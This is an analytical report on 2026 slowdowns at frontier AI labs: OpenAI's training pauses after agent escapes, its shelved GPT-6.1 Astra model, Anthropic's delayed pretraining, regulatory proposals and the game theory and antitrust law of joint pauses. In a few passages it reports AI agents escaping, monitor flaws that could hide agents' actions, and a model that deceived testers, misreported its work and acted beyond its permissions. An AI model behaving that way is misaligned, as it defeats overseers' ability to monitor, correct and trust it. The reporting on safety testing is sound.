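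The restart became public only on October 23, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they conducted earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

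### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had designed the model to do more complex tasks without human help in ChatGPT and Codex. Astra was not the model that escaped on September 20.

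Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks. These results may be connected, since a model trained to persist with hard tasks may also keep going when it should stop and ask. If so, more reinforcement learning of the same kind would make the problem worse.

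Jain's remarks imply that a successor would have to stay within its permissions and report its actions accurately. Neither Reuters nor Mint mentions a pass mark.

OpenAI could drop the release without wasting most of the work. Jain described faults in the model's behaviour, which developers mostly shape in the later stages of training. OpenAI could keep the pretrained base, the model as it stood before RL, and retrain it with different rewards, losing the RL work and some sales. It could also let employees use the shelved model once internal use of frontier models resumed on October 1. It is unclear from public reports whether OpenAI did either.

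### What OpenAI sold in the meantime

OpenAI still had other models to sell. It stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in GPT-6 Astra's second week because demand was so high that it needed to keep capacity for existing subscribers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, which reportedly comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If that is right and the lower cost comes from using less chip time, customers lost little when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's own researchers could run about five times as many agents on the same hardware.

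The revenue figures from these weeks are weakly sourced. On August 13 The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, at more than $40 billion. On September 29 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the second figure. The implied growth of up to 75 percent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have counted different things. The figures are too unreliable to show that the pauses cost OpenAI nothing, but they give no sign that it was losing business. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, an August newsletter, described the business as at "an inflection point", with sales to companies overtaking sales to consumers.

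In August, Siegler listed running out of chips among the cynical explanations for why labs pause, and strong demand gives this some support. But OpenAI could have moved chips from training to customers without telling anyone, so it had little apparent reason to invent an embarrassing escape as cover. The new monitoring also uses more compute, which OpenAI would probably have avoided if its main aim were to save compute.

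### How much the pauses slowed OpenAI

The two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so if OpenAI's models had stopped improving entirely on all 25 days, the loss would have been 14 × 25/365, or about one point. Delaying all progress by the full 39 days would raise the loss to one and a half points. A difference that small would be almost impossible to see in the scores of later models, because release dates and test results vary by more than that.

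Most other research continued, so the true loss could be much smaller, but it could also be larger because the disruption outlasted the official pauses. OpenAI said in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources to safety. Engineers who spend September isolating networks have less time to improve models, even if every training run has resumed.

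The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the share left for the work falls to 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it falls to √0.83, or about 91 percent of its previous level. That loses about one month of progress every year the monitoring stays in place. This overstates the effect, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its research compute in this way and pretraining involves little inference. Still, a permanent safety measure of this sort could slow a lab more than a widely reported pause.

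One reading of these events is that a lab can stop even under heavy commercial pressure, which counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI had enormous compute bills, yet it dropped a flagship release just before its developer conference. No law required this, and no rival had agreed to do the same. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

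The other reading is that OpenAI paused to make repairs. Both pauses followed an escape and ended once the company was satisfied with its fixes. Between the two pauses, it released the most capable model it had ever sold. The August newsletter says that "the point is not to stop progress". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, and OpenAI was pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

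The second reading fits the training pauses better. They show that OpenAI will stop for a week or two when something has gone visibly wrong, but not that it has decided to slow its AI development overall. The second reading fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had harmed any customer and gave up a product it could probably have sold. But that decision restricted sales and, as far as outsiders know, did not restrict research.

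OpenAI's compute records would be the best evidence for settling the matter. Capability research really slowed if the chips freed by the pauses went to safety work or stood idle, but if they went to other capability experiments, OpenAI only changed the order of its work. The planned and actual start dates of the large RL run would show how much of the 39 days was a real delay, and usage logs would show whether employees worked with GPT-6.1 Astra after September. METR and Redwood have already reviewed OpenAI's internal systems once, so an outside check of such records is plausible. If OpenAI paused for months because its safety research had fallen behind its models, even though no agent had escaped, that would also be strong evidence for the first reading.

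## Anthropic delays its next training run by six weeks, November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. OpenAI had stopped training because its agents had escaped, but no such incident prompted Anthropic's decision. Unlike the earlier Mythos delay, this one postponed the training of a new model.

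Anthropic delayed the run to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

### What stopped and what carried on

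Anthropic's hold on releases was a separate decision from the six-week training delay, though some headlines described the six weeks as a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse classifiers improved. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Those limits could have slowed research directly, but their effect depends on how long they lasted and which work they covered, which Johnson does not report.

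Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes some of the security work. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So it did use the extra time, though the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were.

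Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also kept selling its models. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile Freedom Bunker post about the essay.

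### What six weeks is worth

At 14 to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 to 1.7 points.

Six weeks of progress is small compared with a year's, but large compared with the gaps between labs. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for that reason. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, which would be worth about 3.6 points. In the spring, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking test 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. A 42-day delay would have used up almost three-quarters of that lead. Rivals did not wait this time either. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18.

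The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than 1.7 points, because its methods keep improving in the meantime. If they improve three- to sixfold a year, the range used earlier, the same chips would yield 3^(42/365) to 6^(42/365) times as much effective compute after 42 days, or about 1.13 to 1.23 times. Normal growth, from both more training compute and better methods, would multiply effective compute by 1.37 to 1.48 over the same period. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so better methods alone would provide about 40 to 50 percent of the normal capability gain. That leaves a loss of one point or slightly less. Any chips that arrive before January would reduce it further.

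Amodei similarly judged that smaller-scale research would offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The staff transfers could outlast the delay, but they may not slow research much. A rough relation derived from Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview makes progress proportional to staff output raised to the power of 0.19. The exponent is small because experiments also need compute. Losing a tenth of staff output would therefore slow progress by about 2 percent. Senior leaders probably contribute more than their share of headcount, so the real effect could be larger.

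Anthropic could easily afford to wait. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it filed before going public. Unlike in 2025, it did not depend on investors' patience from month to month.

### The law Amodei wants

Amodei presented these steps as a first, voluntary version of rules that he wants Congress to impose on every company at or near the frontier. He proposed five principles:

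- **Risk assessments.** Labs would assess a frontier model before they begin training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside body would test the models. Regulators could block a release, and also training or use inside the lab, if the risk to society were unacceptable.
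- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each lab with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching safeguards, an approach Amodei prefers to capping compute.

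Labs now decide for themselves when to start and stop training, so the power to block internal training would be the largest change from current practice. It would also make the other rules enforceable. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

There is no bill yet, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei named no text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Democrats had won the House in November and promised to make AI regulation a priority, but President Trump could veto a bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes.

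### Waiting 14, 60 or 90 days

Anthropic is testing a shorter waiting period on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on making later models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

The history of Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of each length of wait. Anthropic's staff began using it on February 24, and the company released the next model in its class, Mythos 5, on June 9. Counting from February 24, a 14-day wait would have left 91 days before that release in which Mythos Preview could help with capability research. A 60-day wait would have left 45 days. A 90-day wait would have left only 15, so Mythos Preview could have contributed very little to Mythos 5.

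Anthropic announced models of this class on April 7, June 9 and November 9, which are 63 and 153 days apart, or 108 on average. Judging by its number, Mythos 5.2 is probably an update of Mythos 5 on the same pretrained base. New base models are therefore likely to be further apart, and a waiting period would take up a smaller share of the time between them. If the rule also covers updates that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the shorter intervals between announcements are the right comparison.

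The progress a lab loses by waiting also depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, keeping the new model out of capability research for *w* days sets the lab back *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Waiting period | Share of a 108-day interval | Cost if the new model speeds research up by 10% | Cost if it doubles the speed | Most generations in a year |
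|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 1.3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 56% | 5.5 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 83% | 8.2 days | 45 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that each model has to help build the next and that training takes no time. Anthropic now announces a model in its top class three to four times a year, so even a 90-day wait would allow that pace.

At today's speeds, then, a waiting period would slow a lab only slightly. It would matter mainly if AI models began to build their successors within days or weeks. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. A 90-day wait would limit a fully automated lab to about four generations of models a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, too many for people to study each model properly before it helped build the next.

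Much would depend on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A lab could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and use each one immediately. An agency would have to add up small improvements to prevent this.

### OpenAI proposes a limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in intellectual ability. Altman and Brockman wrote that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

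They proposed two principles. The first is a limit on how far AI may exceed humans, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test should mainly be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

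To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* successive pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next piece is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has promised to publish its scores over time.

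Perplexity would be hard to use as a legal threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. A lab could probably use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity.

OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast they improve. OpenAI's limit could in principle stop progress altogether, which no waiting period would do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The proposal will not slow progress until someone settles those questions. Altman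 called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Whether anyone can check

Anthropic's own documents are the only public evidence for both the original training date and the new one. A critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused the company of missing its schedule and then presenting the delay as restraint, which outsiders can't rule out.

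But evaluators inside the company could find out by looking at what Anthropic's chips were running in November and whether the preparations for pretraining were complete. Six researchers from METR have had nearly the same access as employees since mid-October, and SecureBio and Accenture also have evaluators there. The public might still have to take the evaluators' word for it. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

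The 14-day rule is harder to check than the six-week delay because it depends on the purpose of each piece of research. Finding out why a model misbehaves, for example, can also show how to make it more capable. Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. It could make the rule easier to check by logging every job that used a new model during the wait and letting METR inspect the log. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" when he argued for a law.

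### The prospectus and the shares

On October 26, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in its prospectus that it had "recently" postponed pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights. This was very probably the same six-week delay, although the prospectus gave the risk of theft as the reason and Amodei later added alignment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the delay as a risk to its business.

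Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be true, because a delay can make a model safer and still cost money. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies about to go public usually disclose long lists of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something. The objection does show that Anthropic had decided on the delay before the end of November.

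In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That plan would give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its own waiting period short.

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. They rose 15.86 percent on the day of the essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). That rise is not enough to conclude that investors thought the delay was harmless or welcomed it.

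But the shares had several other reasons to rise. They had already gained about 11 percent on the previous trading day. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes after the close on November 30, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reports that several banks had just issued their first ratings of the stock and recommended buying it. The price was also very unstable, falling to $73.85 on November 25 and reaching $123.20 on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). One day's movement in such a stock is not enough to isolate the effect of the delay. At most, it suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

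### Too small a slowdown

Many people who worry about AI risk thought Amodei had offered far too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

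Amodei rejects a complete halt and argues that a company can pull its competitors towards better practice by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks the standard Anthropic is racing towards is "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic, by staying at the frontier, induces other labs to race to superintelligence.

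Yoon is right about the near term. If each new model sped research up by a tenth, a 60-day wait would set a lab back only about five or six days per model, and better methods and more chips could easily outweigh that. His criticism is weaker for full self-improvement, because the wait would then limit the number of generations. But the wait would not limit how much better each generation was, so four very large steps in a year could still be dangerous.

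Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that regulators could judge the steps. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future, so approving models one by one could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection applies less to a waiting period than to the testing rules, because a waiting period takes effect automatically, without anyone certifying that a model is safe. Someone would still have to decide which models it covers.

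### Who would gain from the rules

Others suspect that Anthropic wants the rules for its own benefit. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve themselves, often by keeping competitors out. Amodei acknowledged the accusation in his September essay. After Part 2, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules which only companies with large legal teams could satisfy would let the incumbents "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase.

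This worry is reasonable for testing, audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a smaller company almost as much as a larger one. A lab that has just reached the frontier would have far less money than Anthropic to pay for them. The proposed law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but they would face its full cost as soon as they caught up.

The waiting period, by contrast, would keep the leader from using its best model in capability research for 60 to 90 days, which is a large part of a lead of a few months. A company too far behind for the law to cover could use its own models at once. The rule would tend to help the labs chasing Anthropic if Anthropic is ahead, but it would help Anthropic if Anthropic is behind, so whether the charge of self-interest holds depends partly on who is leading when the law takes effect.

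The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. Capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, he says, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than the essay does. In October, a 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have sought a court order against a model, and it would have had to show an imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Soon after the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his essay, which called for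 nearly the opposite of the draft.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. As a test, he proposed that someone write the federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

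## Promises to slow down if the others do

A lab that stops training for long on its own may let a less careful rival take the lead. Several lab leaders have therefore said they would slow down more if their competitors did the same. Anthropic made this conditional promise in June 2026, and by mid-September leaders at four frontier labs had endorsed slower development. No group of labs is known to have agreed to slow down since then.

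### How the promise developed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every lab to pause training for six months, but none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still dismissed the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress. He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them not to.

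A month later Anthropic weakened its own promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Amodei said in a 2025 interview, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that other companies had followed with their own policies within a few months. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

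In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay, Amodei argued for keeping such policies flexible. He wrote that when a company has to follow a fixed list of requirements, those that matter little can take up 95 percent of its effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. That is a fair argument against detailed checklists, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed a general pledge to stop. Fear of losing ground to competitors is a better explanation.

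In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It said that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic compared the task to verifying arms-control treaties, which took decades to develop, and thought an AI pause would be harder to verify because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

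Critics noticed that "we expect that we would" is weaker than "we will". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused the company of racing ahead while asking the government to save the public from Anthropic. But Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before.

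In June, Amodei proposed that outside experts test the largest models and that the government have the power to block a dangerous release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He did not propose a general slowdown. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They could press for a slower pace, but they do not set their employers' training schedules.

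By September 12 Amodei had adopted the letter's phrase, writing that "we must slow the pace". Under his three-step plan, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

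Endorsements followed within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three gave a date or duration, or named a training run that his company would postpone, so they answered none of the questions that Anthropic had said a credible pause must answer.

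Amodei's position changed less between January and September than the two essays' language suggests. In September he still thought that a slowdown in democratic countries could last only as long as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. But he now thought a slowdown within that limit was worth having. Faster AI research and the July attack, which both came after the January essay, had persuaded him.

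The government responded with a voluntary agreement on oversight. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company could meet all of these commitments without delaying the training of any model.

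### When a promise is enough

Whether a conditional promise can work depends on what each lab would do if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Suppose two equally matched labs, A and B, can each slow down or race. A lab scores 100 if it safely builds very powerful AI first, 40 if its rival does so safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, if both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and an average score of 70. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time, so racing is worth 94 and slowing is worth 46. The payoffs below are these values multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, rounded to whole numbers. The inputs are illustrative.

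| Choices | Disaster risk, low-danger case | Payoffs to A and B | Disaster risk, high-danger case | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5% | 67, 67 | 5% | 67, 67 |
| A races, B slows | 10% | 85, 41 | 35% | 61, 30 |
| A slows, B races | 10% | 41, 85 | 35% | 30, 61 |
| Both race | 20% | 56, 56 | 50% | 35, 35 |

In the low-danger case, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 85 instead of 67 if B slows down, and 56 instead of 41 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 56 each, although they would get 67 each if both slowed down.

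The high-danger case is an assurance game, in which each lab wants to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too. If B slows down, A gets 67 by slowing down and 61 by racing. If B races, A gets 30 by slowing down and 35 by racing. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is at least 49 percent likely to do so.

Proof that a rival has slowed down, perhaps from outside evaluators, is therefore very useful in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma it does not help by itself, because a lab that knows its rival has slowed down still gains 18 points by racing. Only a penalty of more than 18 points would change its choice, and breaking a promise made on X carries no such penalty.

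Which of the two games the labs are playing depends on how dangerous they think racing is. If A expects B to slow down, A does better by racing as long as it thinks the resulting risk of disaster is below about 29 percent. That threshold would rise to about 47 percent if A thought a rival's success was as bad as a disaster, and so scored it 0. If racing gave A only a 60 percent chance of beating a slower rival, rather than 90 percent, the threshold would instead fall to 12.5 percent. So a lab is more likely to keep its promise if it fears the technology, is fairly relaxed about its rivals and doubts that a few months' head start would be decisive.

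A large lead can also give a lab reason to slow down alone. Suppose A would win 90 percent of the time if both labs raced, and 60 percent of the time if it slowed down while B raced. At the high-danger risks, slowing down would be worth 49 to A and racing 47, so A should slow down alone. This is roughly the logic of Anthropic's February policy, which left open the possibility of a pause when the company was well ahead. An evenly matched lab could also have reason to slow down alone if it thought that a second racer made disaster much more likely. If the risk with both racing were 70 percent, racing would be worth 21 to that lab and slowing down 30.

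Anthropic's June report describes both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. The company expected to slow down if others verifiably did, as a lab would in an assurance game. But it also said the incentive to defect quietly was "enormous" because whoever continued could inherit the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. These statements are consistent if Anthropic sees the situation as an assurance game and suspects that some rivals do not. In that case the least worried lab decides the outcome, because once it races, the more worried labs do better by racing too.

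The table leaves out that labs choose repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Each lab could slow down at first and speed up again if it caught another cheating. That threat works only if labs catch the cheating quickly, before a secret training run produces a decisive lead.

### More racers, and better-informed ones

There are at least five frontier labs in the United States, and they know a good deal about one another's models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams and their knowledge of one another affect the danger. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team has a degree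 of enmity *e* towards the others, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

if *μ* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows its rival is close behind takes very few precautions. With *μ* at 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

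| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three rows. But more teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Less enmity lowers the risk. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 67 to 45 percent.

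Frontier labs today are close to the bottom row, since they publish test results and can try each other's products. Evaluators who check a slowdown could make this worse if they let labs see how near their rivals are. The evaluators could avoid much of this problem by reporting only whether a lab had kept to the agreed limits. We can't tell from the model how well that would work, because its teams never make agreements. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, so it overstates the pressure if several labs can prosper together.

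### Why an agreement might be illegal

Even if labs trusted each other, they could break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell products, so Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might well treat it as illegal per se.

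The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards exist. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compared four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each lab decides for itself. This raises little concern, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
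- **A contract between labs.** This is the riskiest version, since the labs promise each other to restrict their output.
- **A shared auditor.** Each lab signs separately with the same outside body, which tells all of them when to pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.
- **A legal requirement.** Labs that pause because the law obliges them to do not violate antitrust law.

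Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause by the labs more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a successful defence in an antitrust case. When an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because bidding led to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm.

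Existing antitrust protections don't go far enough. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual harm for ventures that notify the government. It would probably cover shared safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so it may not cover a pause. Lawyers at Holland & Knight likewise concluded in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection.

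Federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors gave companies some reassurance until the antitrust agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter post. Even the old guidelines offered automatic protection mainly to partners whose combined market share was 20 percent or less, and the leading labs' combined share would probably be higher.

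Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is the new name of Musk's xAI.) Public statements of support are weak evidence of a deal. Courts have held that competitors may act alike, and even monitor one another, as long as they have not agreed to act alike. But the suit shows that labs can be sued over a slowdown before any of them has signed an agreement.

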